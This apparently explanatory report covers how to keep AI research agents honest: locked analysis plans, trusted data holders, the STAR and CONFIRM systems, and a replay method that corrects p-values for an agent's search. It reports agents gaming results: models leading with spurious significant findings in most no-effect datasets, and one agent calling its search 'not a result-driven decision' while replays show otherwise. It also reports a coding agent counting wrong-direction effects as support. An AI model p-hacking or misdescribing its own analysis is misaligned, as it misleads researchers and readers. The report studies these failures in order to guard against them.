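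The promise of publication works for human researchers because they get a paper whatever they find, but it would need a replacement for agents. An agent has no use for a paper, and no journal could promise its user 60 papers a day. Posting verdicts automatically in a registry would keep null results visible, but would give the user no reason to submit a plan. Access to data might provide one, since an organisation that holds records the economist needs can require an approved plan before her agent uses them.

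### A separate data holder

Suppose a state labour office holds unpublished payroll records. It gives the economist's agent a description of the variables and some scrambled data for testing its code. The agent writes a plan and deposits it in a registry. The office checks that the code it receives matches the registered plan, and then has two options.

The data holder can release the records to the agent. The agent could not have searched them before it filed the plan, but it can now run any analysis it likes, so readers still have to compare the paper with the plan. The records also no longer count as unseen data for any later plan by this agent or its user.

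Or the office can keep the records, run the code itself and return only the verdict. The agent then can't try other analyses, and the office knows how many plans it has tested. If the agent submitted 100 plans, the office could publish all 100 verdicts. The office would need to restrict the output to what the plan lists, because a script could otherwise print individual records, and even an error message might reveal something about the data.

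This arrangement still allows exploration if the holder divides the data. *STAR* (Servan-Schreiber, Kraska and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records covering about 40,000 patients. Its owner could have released 30,000 records for researchers to explore and kept 10,000 for testing the hypotheses they found. Every test on the 10,000 would still count towards the total. *STAR* also describes a proposal by Dwork and colleagues in which the holder answers a limited number of questions and adds random noise to each answer. The noise makes it harder to tailor a hypothesis to the held-back records, but it can also change the outcome of a test.

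A data holder can do all this with ordinary computers, but readers have to trust it to keep the data safe, run the right code and report every result. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues point out that readers may not have that trust, for example when a drug company holds the data on its own product. The holder also takes on a lot of work, especially if agents send it requests around the clock.

### Certifying each test

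STAR divides the data holder's role so that readers don't have to trust a single organisation. It works in four steps:

1. The data owner encrypts the dataset and splits the decryption key among several servers, which different universities might run.
2. The researcher's software calculates most of the test on the encrypted data. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows additions and a few multiplications without decrypting anything.
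3. The servers together carry out the final division, which this kind of encryption handles badly, and decrypt the result. No server can decrypt it alone.
4. The servers post the result to a public log that nobody can alter, along with the type of test and its place in the sequence. This entry is the test's certificate.

Anyone can then use the log to check whether a result is still significant after all the earlier tests. STAR does this with α-investing, a method that treats the right to make errors as a budget. In one of Servan-Schreiber and colleagues' examples, the budget W starts at 0.05, and a test must have a p-value no higher than

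α = 0.75W / (1 + 0.75W).

A significant result adds 0.0125 to the budget, and a nonsignificant one uses up three-quarters of it. The economist's p-value of 0.03 would pass if it came from the first test on the dataset, where the threshold would be 0.036, but not after one nonsignificant result, which would lower the threshold to 0.009. In simulations with 64 tests per dataset, the method kept the average share of false discoveries to about 5%, even when the data contained no real effects.

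All users of a dataset share this budget, and a careless agent could use it up within minutes. After five failures in a row, the next researcher would need a p-value below about 0.00004. The servers can prevent this by limiting how many tests each person may run.

The prototype took moderate time and money to run. Encrypting datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 rows took up to 32 minutes, and each test took between a few seconds and about nine minutes. The machine for the encrypted calculations cost about $915 a month, and each of the three to five servers cost about $110 a month. But the prototype used a single decryption key and only simulated part of the key-sharing step, because its encryption software did not support that part. It offered only four tests: the t-test, Pearson's correlation, the chi-squared test and analysis of variance. So the economist could correlate wages with employment, but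 could not run a regression that adjusts for other differences between counties.

STAR guarantees that every test is recorded if the data owner does not leak the data and at least one server follows the rules. If the servers also keep the log, most of them must follow the rules. STAR does not require a plan, so an agent could submit tests without any hypothesis, although each test would appear in the log and use up some of the budget. For a confirmatory study, the servers could require a registered plan before they decrypt anything.

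A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, could do the same job with less cryptography. It would decrypt the data in memory that the rest of the computer cannot read, run only permitted tests and sign the results. Readers would have to trust the chip and the machine around it. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues considered this design but did not build it, so they give no figures for its overhead.

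Zero-knowledge proofs, another kind of certificate, let someone prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data behind it. *CoSMeTIC* (Shahid, Ramanan and colleagues, 2026) uses them for clinical studies, and can also prove to each participant whether a particular result included their data. This could expose researchers who p-hack by quietly dropping patients who spoil the result, because a dropped patient could obtain proof of the exclusion.

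These proofs still take a lot of computation. Comparing two simulated groups of 12 people required about 48 minutes of preparatory computation on a machine with 16 virtual processors and 100 GB of memory, while an ordinary computer runs the same test without a proof almost instantly. The file needed to produce the proof for the final statistic was 13 GB, but the file for checking it was only about 3 MB.

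CoSMeTIC also leaves the unencrypted data with the study's managers. They could run 20 analyses in private and produce a valid proof for the best one. Preventing this would require them to commit to the analysis before receiving the data, which again requires a separate data holder. STAR handles this better because researchers never see the raw data.

For most studies, the most practical option seems to be a trustworthy data holder that runs registered code and publishes every verdict. It can run any analysis that an ordinary computer can, including the economist's regression. Cryptography is more useful where the parties cannot agree on whom to trust. Even the strongest certificate covers only the calculation. If Otterson had used one in the first experiment, it would have confirmed that p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶ was the correct result for the recorded data, even though the cut-off replies had made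 those data wrong.

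## CONFIRM: a test of locked plans with fixed reporting rules

A certificate can show that a computer ran the planned test correctly, but not whether the result is worth reporting. In CONFIRM, the brain-imaging system built by Wei and colleagues, a language model writes the plan, ordinary code runs it, and fixed rules determine whether the result is reported. The researchers tested these rules on 489 claims, including 150 that they had deliberately given a flaw.

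### From a plan to a verdict

A CONFIRM plan has six parts:

C = (θ, D_disc, D_rep, Z, M₀, G)

Here θ is the effect under test, including its expected direction. D_disc and D_rep are the cohorts (groups of participants) for the first test and the replication. Z lists the covariates, the variables to adjust for. M₀ is the number of tests the agent declares, and G contains the thresholds for the reporting rules.

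Once the software has hashed and locked the plan, scripts read the outcome data, fit the models and save the results. The language model receives the results only to write a summary, and the software deletes any number in the summary that differs from the saved record.

Five rules, called gates, determine the verdict. The table shows how they apply to the plan about the hippocampus and Alzheimer's disease. That plan uses two collections of brain scans, ADNI for the first test and OASIS3 for the replication.

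| Gate | Default requirement | What the hippocampus plan would need |
|---|---|---|
| Search history and multiplicity | A documented search, and an effect that stays significant after correction for every test tried | p of 0.05 or less, if the one declared comparison was the only one |
| Measured confounds | Adjustment for any recorded site, scanner, field-strength or software difference associated with the predictor | No difference between patients and healthy people in field strength or software version, since the plan adjusts only for site and scanner |
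| Power | At least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations | About 175 people per group, for a simple comparison at the 5% level |
| Analytic stability | Agreement from at least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses | A significantly smaller hippocampus in at least 15 of 24 analyses |
| Independent replication | The same direction and p < 0.05 in every replication cohort | A significantly smaller hippocampus in OASIS3 too |

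Wei and colleagues use this plan to illustrate the format and give no verdict for it.

The first gate doesn't rely on the agent's own count of its tests. It uses

M_eff = max(declared, logged, observed),

where "logged" is the number of tests in the agent's interaction history and "observed" is the number of measures the code actually fitted. For a claim about a single measure, the p-value must be no higher than 0.05/M_eff. If the hippocampus plan declared one test but the log showed twelve, the threshold would fall from 0.05 to 0.0042, and a p-value of 0.03 would fail.

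Correcting for the largest of the three counts works when they all cover the same tests. But an agent could try 12 measures before writing its plan and then fit 10 different ones under the plan. It would have had 22 chances of a false positive, and the gate would correct for only 12. The gate fails a claim if its search history is unknown, but it cannot detect a session missing from a log that looks complete.

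The 24 alternative analyses in the stability gate come from including or omitting head size, including or omitting scan site, three ways of treating outliers and two types of regression. Half of them omit scan site, so a real effect that appears only after adjustment for site could succeed in at most 12 and would fail the stability gate, even though the confound gate may require that adjustment. A plan can avoid this by declaring a different set of analyses. Lowering the required share of successful analyses to 50% did not change the benchmark results.

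Users choose one of three reporting standards before seeing any results. "Screen" requires only the multiplicity and confound gates, "Replicate" adds the replication gate, and "Full" requires all five gates.

### A claim withheld and then repaired

CONFIRM withheld, for example, the claim that among healthy people, older age is associated with larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The plan used one part of OASIS3 for the first test and another for the replication. It adjusted for sex, head size and site, but not for the version of FreeSurfer, the program that measured the brain structures. The scans had been processed with four versions, and the version used was associated with age. If one version tended to give larger ventricle measurements, it could have produced part of the apparent age effect, so the claim failed the confound gate.

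The software gave the language model this diagnosis and a list of things it could not change, including the question, the expected direction, the datasets and the thresholds. The model proposed three revisions:

- **Add the software version as a covariate.** This passed every gate.
- **Add the version and include only people aged 65 or older.** The software rejected this without running it, because the age limit was not among the permitted subgroups.
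- **Add the version and test a pattern across six brain regions.** This also passed every gate.

The two successful revisions passed on the same data as the original claim, after correction for every analysis tried. Both passed again when the software tested them on holdout data, which it had kept out of the search. The original claim failed on the holdout data, presumably because its plan still left out the software version.

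Ventricles are well known to grow with age, so the withheld claim was almost certainly true. The gate had found a fault in the analysis that was easy to repair. However, the gate does not check whether the omitted variable changes the estimate. A plan fails if the variable is associated with the predictor at the 5% level, which even a trivial association can reach in a large dataset. A plan that omits all four variables has about a 19% chance of failing even if none is related to the predictor (1 − 0.95⁴, if the tests are independent).

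### How the benchmark works

The benchmark, NeuroClaimBench, started with 544 items. The researchers removed 40 because the question did not clearly match the plan, and 15 because the analysis would not run. That left 339 research claims and 150 controls, each built around a standard study design with one deliberate flaw:

| Type of control | Number | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Site-confounded | 42 | The groups come mostly from different scan sites, and the plan does not adjust for site |
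| Broad-search | 42 | Someone ran many tests and picked a significant one without correction |
| Random-label | 42 | The diagnoses are shuffled, so any effect is noise |
| Underpowered | 21 | The sample is too small |
| Nonreplicating | 3 | The effect does not appear in the second cohort |

To label the research claims from the published literature, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each assessed a fixed set of papers for every claim. Claude Opus 4.8 arbitrated, and neuroimaging experts reviewed and finalised the labels. This produced 96 labels, 49 of them provisional because the models agreed less on them. Another 221 claims had no direct evidence in the literature, so they do not count towards the scores.

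A "literature-supported" claim has support in published papers but may still be false. Brain imaging research has problems with small samples and flexible analysis, so a method that rejects such a claim may be right. The labels are useful for comparing methods, but not for measuring how often each method reaches the truth.

### The results

Wei and colleagues compared CONFIRM with four other ways of deciding what to report. The first, from *VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026), counted a hypothesis as supported if p was below 0.05 and the effect was in the expected direction. The second required three GPT-5.5 reviewers, acting as a biostatistician, a neuroscientist and a methodologist, to all accept the claim. Its reviewer prompts came from *NeuroClaw Technical Report* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent for running brain-imaging studies reproducibly. The third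 used a single GPT-5.5 judge. The fourth was a simple filter that accepted any claim with p below 0.05 and an effect in the expected direction in every cohort.

The table covers all 150 controls and the claims about a single brain measure, which all the methods could judge. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Literature-supported claims accepted (of 31) | Literature-unsupported claims accepted (of 15) | All controls accepted (of 150) | Controls accepted, leaving out site-confounded ones (of 108) |
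|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS rule | 65% | 40% | 38% | 15 |
| NeuroClaw panel | 48% | 13% | 23% | 1 |
| Single GPT-5.5 judge | 55% | 20% | 29% | 2 |
| Significance filter | 52% | 13% | 28% | 1 |
| CONFIRM-Screen | 61% | 40% | 3% | 5 |
| CONFIRM-Replicate | 48% | 13% | 1% | 1 |
| CONFIRM-Full | 48% | 13% | 0% | 0 |

CONFIRM accepted at most 3% of the controls, compared with 23% to 38% for the other methods. Of its standards, Screen accepted the most literature-supported claims, 61%, but it also accepted six of the 15 claims that the literature did not support. The Full standard was much stricter, but it did no better than the significance filter on research claims. Full accepted 15 of the 31 supported claims and the filter accepted 16, and each accepted two of the 15 unsupported ones. These figures are imprecise because there were so few claims, and the 95% confidence interval for Full's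 48% acceptance rate on supported claims runs from 30% to 67%.

CONFIRM's advantage therefore comes from the controls, mostly the site-confounded ones. CONFIRM rejected all of these, while the other methods accepted 79% to 100% of them. Among the remaining 108 controls, the significance filter accepted only one, fewer than CONFIRM-Screen.

The language models' failure on site confounding is still an important result because the GPT-5.5 reviewers and judge had the same evidence as CONFIRM, including how strongly scan site was associated with the groups, and accepted nearly all of the site-confounded claims. The errors made by the rule from Stoffl and colleagues are unsurprising, since it has no check for confounds. The experiment did not test whether the language models would have done better if explicitly told to reject any plan that omits an associated site variable. The reviewers' prompts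 also came from a system designed mainly to make analyses run and repeat reliably, so their score is weak evidence of how the complete NeuroClaw agent would perform.

A wider set of 70 claims included patterns across many brain regions. The literature supported 51 of these claims, and CONFIRM-Full withheld 30 of the 51 (59%). Of those 30, 26 (87%) failed to replicate in the second cohort, and 22 failed the multiplicity gate. Wei and colleagues conclude that these effects do not hold in these datasets under a plan fixed in advance.

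Some of the published effects may be false, but failing the replication gate does not prove it. If an effect is real and the second cohort has 80% power to detect it, the replication will still fail one time in five. A plan that requires significance in two such cohorts would fail 36% of the time. A real effect can also fail to replicate because participants, scanners or diagnostic criteria differ between cohorts.

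### Which gates mattered

The researchers also removed one gate at a time from the Full standard. Removing the confound gate raised acceptance of controls by 24 percentage points. Removing the replication gate raised acceptance of controls by only two points, but raised acceptance of claims unsupported by the literature by 26. Removing the power gate raised acceptance of controls by one point, and removing the stability gate or either half of the search-history gate changed nothing.

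For single-measure claims, correction for multiple tests still applies after its own gate is removed, because the stability gate requires each alternative analysis to meet the same corrected threshold. The researchers would have to remove the correction from both gates to measure its effect, so removing only its own gate does not show that the correction is useless.

A more basic problem is that the controls break the rules that the gates check. A site-confounded control leaves out a site variable that differs between the groups, and the confound gate rejects any plan that does so. The gate's perfect score therefore shows that the code works as designed, but not how CONFIRM would handle a confound that nobody recorded, or one outside the gate's list, such as patient movement in the scanner. Wei and colleagues accept that the gates cover only recorded analyses and measured confounds, and that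 passing them does not establish biological truth.

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, a similar system that also seals plans with a hash and reviews claims against written rules. It shares one author with CONFIRM, Vince Calhoun. A schizophrenia study revealed a flaw that the system's designers had not foreseen. The hypothesis was that patients differed from healthy people more in the connections between brain networks than in the connections within them. After a server fault, a general-purpose coding agent took over and counted every significant result as support, even when the effect ran in the wrong direction, so support looked almost universal. The automated review missed the error, and a person found it by inspecting the code and results.

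After the correction, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis. All the comparisons that used either of two common connectivity measures supported it, and none that used two other measures did. A gate with a 60% threshold would fail this claim without showing that the answer depends on how researchers measure connectivity. Brain Researcher recorded the claim as "qualified" and listed the conditions.

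The developers then added a check on direction and tested the review on 60 prepared cases, and it accepted none of the 16 invalid ones. Chen and colleagues say this measures internal consistency, not how often flawed claims pass review in real research. The same caution applies to CONFIRM's 150 controls. In a harder test, people unfamiliar with the gates would plant errors in real studies.

### What the lock itself contributed

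All the methods in the comparison judged the same locked plans, so locking was not enough to prevent acceptance rates of 23% to 38%. If a plan leaves out scan site, an agent can follow it exactly and still report a difference between scanners as an effect of disease.

It is still unknown how much the lock reduced false positives. Wei and colleagues report no run in which the agent could change its plan after seeing the results, and the lock stayed in place when they removed individual gates. To measure the lock's effect, the same model could analyse each of the 42 datasets with shuffled diagnoses twice under the same reporting rules, once with a locked plan and once with a plan it could revise. Since these datasets contain no real effect, every supported claim would be a false positive.

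The training data of the models that wrote the plans may also have included some of the findings, since CONFIRM uses well-known cohorts such as ADNI, OASIS3 and the Human Connectome Project. That could help a model choose claims that replicate, but it could not help with shuffled diagnoses, because no published paper contains the shuffled result.

The paper also does not describe sending the hash to an outside registry or timestamping service, so readers must trust whoever runs CONFIRM about when the plan was locked.

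### Searching again after a failure

CONFIRM also ran as a complete agent on 289 plans, most of them for questions that GPT-5.5 had proposed. The Full standard confirmed 74 and withheld 215. The researchers then repeated the tests on holdout data where they could:

| | Initially confirmed | Initially withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Plans tested on holdout data | 65 | 144 |
| Passed all five gates | 16 (25%) | 5 (3%) |
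| Passed the replication gate | 41 (63%) | 22 (15%) |

The verdicts were clearly informative, but a "confirmed" verdict was weaker than it sounds. Much of the drop to 25% came from the power gate, as 22 of the 65 confirmed plans failed only that gate. Even if those 22 had counted as passes, 27 of the 65 (42%) would still have failed.

The follow-up search started from the 215 withheld plans and worked like the repair of the ventricle claim. GPT-5.5 could propose up to five revisions per plan in each of three rounds. A revision could switch to a related outcome, so it did not always test the original claim. Each new analysis lowered the significance threshold, so if a plan declared one test and the search tried 15 revisions, the threshold fell to 0.05/16, or about 0.003. The original plan's verdict remained "withheld".

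The researchers varied what the model received after a plan failed: CONFIRM's diagnosis, only the fact that the plan had failed, or a prompt to criticise its own work (a method called Self-Refine).

| | CONFIRM's diagnosis | Failure notice only | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the language model | 653 | 765 | 1,301 |
| Revisions tested | 2,971 | 3,073 | 2,161 |
| Revisions that passed all gates | 70 | 49 | 54 |
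| Original plans with a successful revision | 11% | 9% | 11% |
| Success rate on holdout data | 17% | 7% | 9% |

The diagnosis produced more successful revisions than self-criticism with fewer calls, but it did not rescue a larger share of the original plans. Its advantage on holdout data is more important, because revisions can pass on the search data by luck. Still, 83% of its 70 candidates failed on the holdout data. An agent that stopped after the search and reported all 70 as findings would probably have been wrong about most of them, at least by CONFIRM's standard.

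As a stress test, the researchers also ran a much larger search on the 150 controls, with up to ten rounds and ten revisions per round. None of the 10,716 revisions passed. This is good evidence that persistence alone does not get an agent through the gates. However, the rules still prevented agents from changing their question, datasets or thresholds, and without those rules they would have had many more ways to pass.

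### Auditing another agent

CONFIRM can also check claims after another agent has finished its analysis. In the test, a claim counted only if both the NeuroClaw panel and CONFIRM-Full accepted it. This lowered the share of controls accepted from 23% to 0% and kept every literature-supported claim the panel had accepted. Nearly all the panel's errors were site-confounded controls, so the confound gate alone would have removed almost all of them.

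The panel's model also wrote 280 plans of its own, and CONFIRM confirmed 28.6% of them. After the model revised the rest, the share confirmed rose to 37.5% with CONFIRM's diagnoses and 35.4% with self-criticism. On holdout data, only 8.9% of the 280 held up with the diagnoses and 6.4% with self-criticism.

This kind of audit requires the agent to have fixed and timestamped its plan before it saw any results. The benchmark met the first condition automatically because its plans were already frozen, but most agents in ordinary use would meet neither. If the economist's agent had searched her minimum-wage data without a plan, CONFIRM could still test the reported claim for omitted variables or low power. But without a complete log of the search, CONFIRM would have to withhold the claim under its own rules.

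## Changing a locked plan, or correcting for the search instead

A locked plan can cause problems even when the agent follows it perfectly. The code may crash on the real data, an assumption may turn out to be false, or someone may think of a better test halfway through. If the lock forbids every change, the economist has to publish an analysis she knows is wrong, but if it allows whatever change she likes, it doesn't constrain the analysis. She can instead change the plan under rules that let readers judge each change, or do without a plan, let the agent search, and correct the p-value for the search afterwards.

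### Amendments, deviations and new questions

How much a change matters depends on what its author had already seen. Suppose the agent's code crashes on the labour office's scrambled records because two counties have merged. The agent corrects the code and files a new version of the plan, which counts as an amendment. Nobody has seen the real result, so the change cannot be a response to it, and the test keeps its 5% error rate. In *Update your preregistration*, the archive PsychArchives allows such changes until researchers have access to the data. It typically gives the new version its own timestamp and keeps the old one on record.

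Suppose the agent discovers after the run that the file counted seasonal workers twice. Correcting the error may be necessary, but it is a deviation from the plan, and readers can't rule out that the economist would have missed the error if she had liked the result. She should publish the planned result beside the corrected one. Researchers with an accepted registered report must justify any such deviation in the main text, according to ASHA Journals' *What if I need to make unforeseen adjustments to experiments*. The editors may also consult the reviewers who approved the plan. An agent's plan needs a similar outside judge, because otherwise the agent could approve every deviation it makes.

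If the agent instead notices that teenagers worked fewer hours although employment held steady, it has found a new question, and no amendment can turn that finding into a prediction about the same data. Dirnagl (2020), in *Preregistration of exploratory research*, suggests a way to register such work without restricting it. Researchers register a tentative question and some rules, then add to a log whenever new data arrive or they decide what to do next. They may switch outcomes, because readers can see the switch in the log. Dirnagl accepts that researchers could log selectively, but an agent's software could make this harder by recording every step automatically.

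All of this depends on knowing when each change happened. *Multi-Stage Registration* describes a researcher who collected extra participants and removed some data before running any analysis. He reported both changes, but readers couldn't verify that he made them before the analysis, because an ordinary preregistration records the plan at only one point in time. Registering the study in stages would have dated each change. An agent can easily date its own changes by sending each amendment's hash to an outside timestamping service before it continues.

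### When a deviation improves a test

Human researchers often deviate from their plans, and Willroth and Atherton (2024) argue in *Best Laid Plans* that a plan can still be valuable if they document the deviations well. Readers also need a way to judge those deviations. In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, Lakens (2024) proposes asking how each one affects the severity of the test (how likely the test was to reject the claim if it were false) and the validity of the conclusion (whether the analysis supports it). A deviation can raise validity while lowering severity, or raise both.

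Lakens gives five situations in which researchers may need to deviate. The table applies them to the economist's study.

| Situation | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | The statistics office never publishes one month of payrolls | Little loss of severity, since the gap has nothing to do with the result |
| Error in the plan | The code subtracts the two groups in the wrong order | Higher validity, and little room for choice, since there is only one correct order |
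| Missing information | The plan doesn't cover counties that merged | Lower severity, unless she reports every reasonable treatment |
| Violated assumption | The plan treats counties as independent, but those in one state move together | Higher validity, and usually higher severity, because allowing for this tends to widen the interval |
| False auxiliary hypothesis | The plan assumes that employers obey the new minimum wage, but many do not | Possibly higher validity, but lower severity if she defines "obey" after seeing the results |

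The last two examples show why a good reason isn't enough to justify changing a locked plan. Both changes respond to a real fault in the plan, but the first leaves few alternatives and makes a false claim harder to support, while the second lets the economist try several definitions and keep the best.

A plan can make these judgements easier by giving reasons. *Preregistration and Transparency* quotes de Groot's (1969) advice to give a brief rationale for each detail of a plan. If the economist's plan explains that she chose an ordinary standard error because she expected counties to be independent, a reader can see that the change follows from the failure of that assumption.

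### Replacing a model before the first trial

In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) had to change the plan for an experiment on AI agents. The experiment tested whether coding assistants, when asked to install research software, first looked at signatures or other evidence of where it came from. The plan went into a public archive, under restricted access, on 22 August 2026, and the first trial ran on 30 August.

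One of the three registered models, gpt-oss:20b, produced no usable action in any of its four pilot trials. It also returned empty output in 13 diagnostic calls, whatever settings Shan tried. Before any registered trial ran, Shan replaced it with the next candidate on the registered list, qwen2.5-coder:14b. The deposit still names the original model, and a public log records the change.

Shan calls this a deviation, but it came before the results it affected, so it is an amendment in the sense used here. It was a large one, since the replacement model supplied 1,200 of the 1,920 trials. It probably did little harm to the test's severity, because a model that returns nothing gives no evidence of whether assistants check signatures, and the registered list left Shan little choice of replacement. But the results now describe a different model, and readers depend on Shan's own log for the date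 of the swap.

The assistants opened any evidence in only nine of the 1,920 trials. Shan then used a fallback test, presumably because there were so few positive cases, and got p = 0.50. Switching to that test was not a deviation, because the plan already named it. Listing replacements for the parts of an agent's plan that are most likely to fail can likewise prevent many later disputes.

### Checking for deviations automatically

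Comparing papers with their plans by hand is slow. Software can instantly do the simplest part, which is checking whether the code that ran has the same hash as the registered code. It can also catch contradictions before the plan is locked. Shan used a script to compare the configuration file, the conditions in the code and the counts in the written protocol. The script would not have assembled the deposit if they hadn't matched.

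A paper's prose is harder to check, because the same analysis can be described in different words. Gunsilius and colleagues used a language model for a closely related task, judging whether about 3,000 runs of an agent had chosen the same analysis as its first run. The judge, a separate model called GPT-6.1-Sol, compared written descriptions of each analysis, including the outcome, the population and the exclusions. It ignored differences in presentation and could mark a pair as unresolved instead of guessing, which it did for 15 pairs. It reached a verdict on the other 2,985.

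This shows that a model can make such comparisons in bulk, but not how often it gets them right, because the method assumes the matching is correct. The task was also easier than checking a real paper, because each agent had written a self-contained description for the comparison, while a paper may leave out an important exclusion.

In a second exercise, GPT-6.1-Sol reviewed 2,983 analyses for major methodological errors and passed 98.5% of them. After Claude Opus 5.5 audited the verdicts, the pass rate rose to 99.5%, so on balance the audit reversed about two-thirds of the failures. This is a reason for caution about accusations, and a journal that uses a model to look for deviations should have a person confirm each one before acting on it. Researchers could measure such a checker's reliability by switching outcomes or adding exclusions in a set of papers, then counting the changes it misses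 and its false alarms.

Even a perfect comparison of plan and paper can't show whether the agent deviated because the planned result was disappointing. Rerunning the agent on altered data can help show this, and the main alternative to locked plans relies on such reruns.

### Significant findings where there is nothing to find

Gunsilius and colleagues first measured how badly an unrestricted search distorts results. They simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary trial of an employment programme that had no effect. Each dataset covered 2,000 participants at four sites, with half of those at each site assigned to the programme, and recorded nine outcomes after six and twelve months.

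The prompt applied fairly mild pressure. It said the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study" and let the agent explore the data as it saw fit. It also asked the agent to discuss the alternatives and the exploratory nature of the finding. GPT-6-Luna led with a significant result in 98% of its reports, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. A single test chosen in advance would have given a significant result about 5% of the time.

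Testing all 18 combinations of outcome and date would give at least one significant result about 60% of the time if the tests were independent (1 − 0.95¹⁸). Luna's 98% suggests that it also searched subgroups or alternative regressions. In a companion experiment, the programs Luna wrote for its chosen analyses gave significant results in only 4.1% to 5.9% of new datasets with no effect, so the fault was not in its code.

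### The selection multiplier

The proposed correction depends on one number, the selection multiplier λ. Let q be the analysis the agent reports, p_q its p-value, and u the value observed. Then

λ = Pr(agent chooses q | p_q ≤ u) / Pr(agent chooses q),

where both probabilities refer to datasets with no effect. The numerator is how often the agent chooses this analysis when the result looks at least as favourable as the one reported. The denominator is how often it chooses it overall. If the agent ignores the results when choosing, λ is 1.

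A reader wants to know how often such a low p-value would turn up among the no-effect datasets on which the agent chooses q. Bayes' rule gives

Pr(p_q ≤ u | agent chooses q) = Pr(p_q ≤ u) × Pr(agent chooses q | p_q ≤ u) / Pr(agent chooses q).

When there is no effect, a valid test has Pr(p_q ≤ u) = u, and the remaining fraction is λ, so the corrected p-value is λ times the reported one.

Suppose that λ is 2.42 for the economist's result of p = 0.03, and that her agent chooses the analysis of teenagers in small firms on 10% of datasets with no effect. In 10,000 such datasets, it chooses that analysis 1,000 times. The analysis gives a p-value of 0.03 or less in about 300 of the 10,000, and the agent chooses it in 24.2% of those, or about 73. So about 73 of the 1,000 reported results look at least this good by luck. The corrected p-value is 0.03 × 2.42 = 0.073, which is no longer significant.

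The value 2.42 comes from a study of immigration with a different p-value, and for a real agent λ has to be estimated separately for each result. In the earlier example of an agent that chose between two analyses, λ could be calculated because the selection rule was known. It was 2 − p, so the correction gave 2p − p².

### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues estimate it in five steps:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and describes its chosen model and null hypothesis.
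2. Software draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the agent's finished code on each, which takes very little computing.
3. It sorts the subsamples into those where the p-value is as low as the original or lower, and those where it is higher.
4. It starts a fresh copy of the agent, with the same prompt, on a number of subsamples from each group.
5. It counts how often the copies choose the original analysis.

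If the copies choose it at a rate a₁ in the favourable group and a₀ in the other, the corrected value is

p a₁ / (p a₁ + (1 − p) a₀).

The copies should not be able to tell that they are working on a subsample. In early trials, agents noticed when the sample size in the documentation didn't match the data and spent time trying to reconcile the two, so the researchers changed the documentation too. They also drew subsamples without repeating any observation, because duplicate rows could change an agent's behaviour.

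Small subsamples also help because the original data may contain whatever attracted the agent to its analysis, and a smaller subsample inherits less of it. The mathematical guarantee holds in the limit, as the dataset grows and the subsample's share of it shrinks toward zero. For datasets of realistic size, the evidence has to come from simulations.

### How well the correction works

The table compares the agents' reported results with the replay test, which counts a result as significant only if a 95% upper bound on the corrected p-value is below 0.05. The first row uses a simple program that picked the smallest of six p-values 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. Its uncorrected rate follows from that rule. The other rows use GPT-6-Luna.

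| Data | Significant as reported | Significant after correction | One suitable test fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, known selection rule (400 datasets) | 22% | 4.2% | 5% by design |
| No effect, simulated employment programme (99) | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% by design |
| No effect, data from three published studies (102) | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% by design |
| Programme raises employment by 6.2 percentage points (99) | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
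| Programme raises employment by 9.6 percentage points (99) | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

For the three published studies, the researchers shuffled the real treatment or invented one, so that no effect existed.

The correction removed nearly all the inflation, but the samples are small, and five false positives in 99 datasets are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%. The correction was also severe. The median multiplier in the simulated programme was 19, so a typical result would have needed a p-value below about 0.0026 to remain significant. Nineteen of the 99 analyses were so unusual that no copy of the agent chose them again, and the method treated those as not significant.

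The last two rows show how much the search reduces the chance of detecting a real effect. The corrected test detected the smaller effect about half the time, while a single planned test detected it almost four times in five. This comparison favours the planned test, because its author already knew which outcome the programme affected. A more cautious plan could list all 18 combinations of outcome and date and divide the 5% threshold by 18. By a rough calculation, it would detect the smaller effect on employment about 42% of the time and the larger one about 90% of the time, much like the replay test. In this example, therefore, a locked plan gains most of its advantage when the researcher already has a good idea of what to test.

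### Immigration and the minimum wage

Gunsilius and colleagues also tried the method on two real questions. The first was whether immigration reduces support for government welfare, and the data came from surveys of 154,921 people in 46 countries. The prompt was framed as a request from an imaginary pro-immigration think tank that wanted the "most compelling finding". Luna tested six survey questions and led with support for the unemployed, which had the clearest negative estimate (p = 0.0123), although the client would not have welcomed a negative result. Luna logged its search as "a breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

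The replays suggest that Luna's account of its own motives was a poor guide to its behaviour. Luna chose the same analysis again in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples but in only 32 of 500 others, which gives the multiplier of 2.42. The corrected p-value is 0.030, so the result remains significant.

This study also shows how quickly evidence about agents can go out of date. Miao and colleagues (2026) found that agents told to hold pro- or anti-immigration views tended to report matching results. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which found a significant negative effect in 13 of 18 anti-immigration runs. But with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no run reported a significant result in line with its assigned views. A replay doesn't depend on such findings because it measures the agent that did the work.

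The second question was close to the economist's own. Luna received the data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and Pennsylvania, which had not. The prompt asked for the most statistically compelling finding among the defensible analyses. Luna reported that the minimum-wage increase added 2.97 full-time-equivalent employees per restaurant (p = 0.025). Card and Krueger had estimated 2.30 (p = 0.055).

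The researchers replayed Luna on 3,000 subsamples. It chose its original analysis in 12.6% of the favourable ones and 7.2% of the others, so λ was 1.72 and the corrected p-value was 0.043. Its upper bound was 0.052, just above the threshold, so the result was no longer significant under the cautious version of the test. GPT-6.1-Sol's λ was 1.98, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.053.

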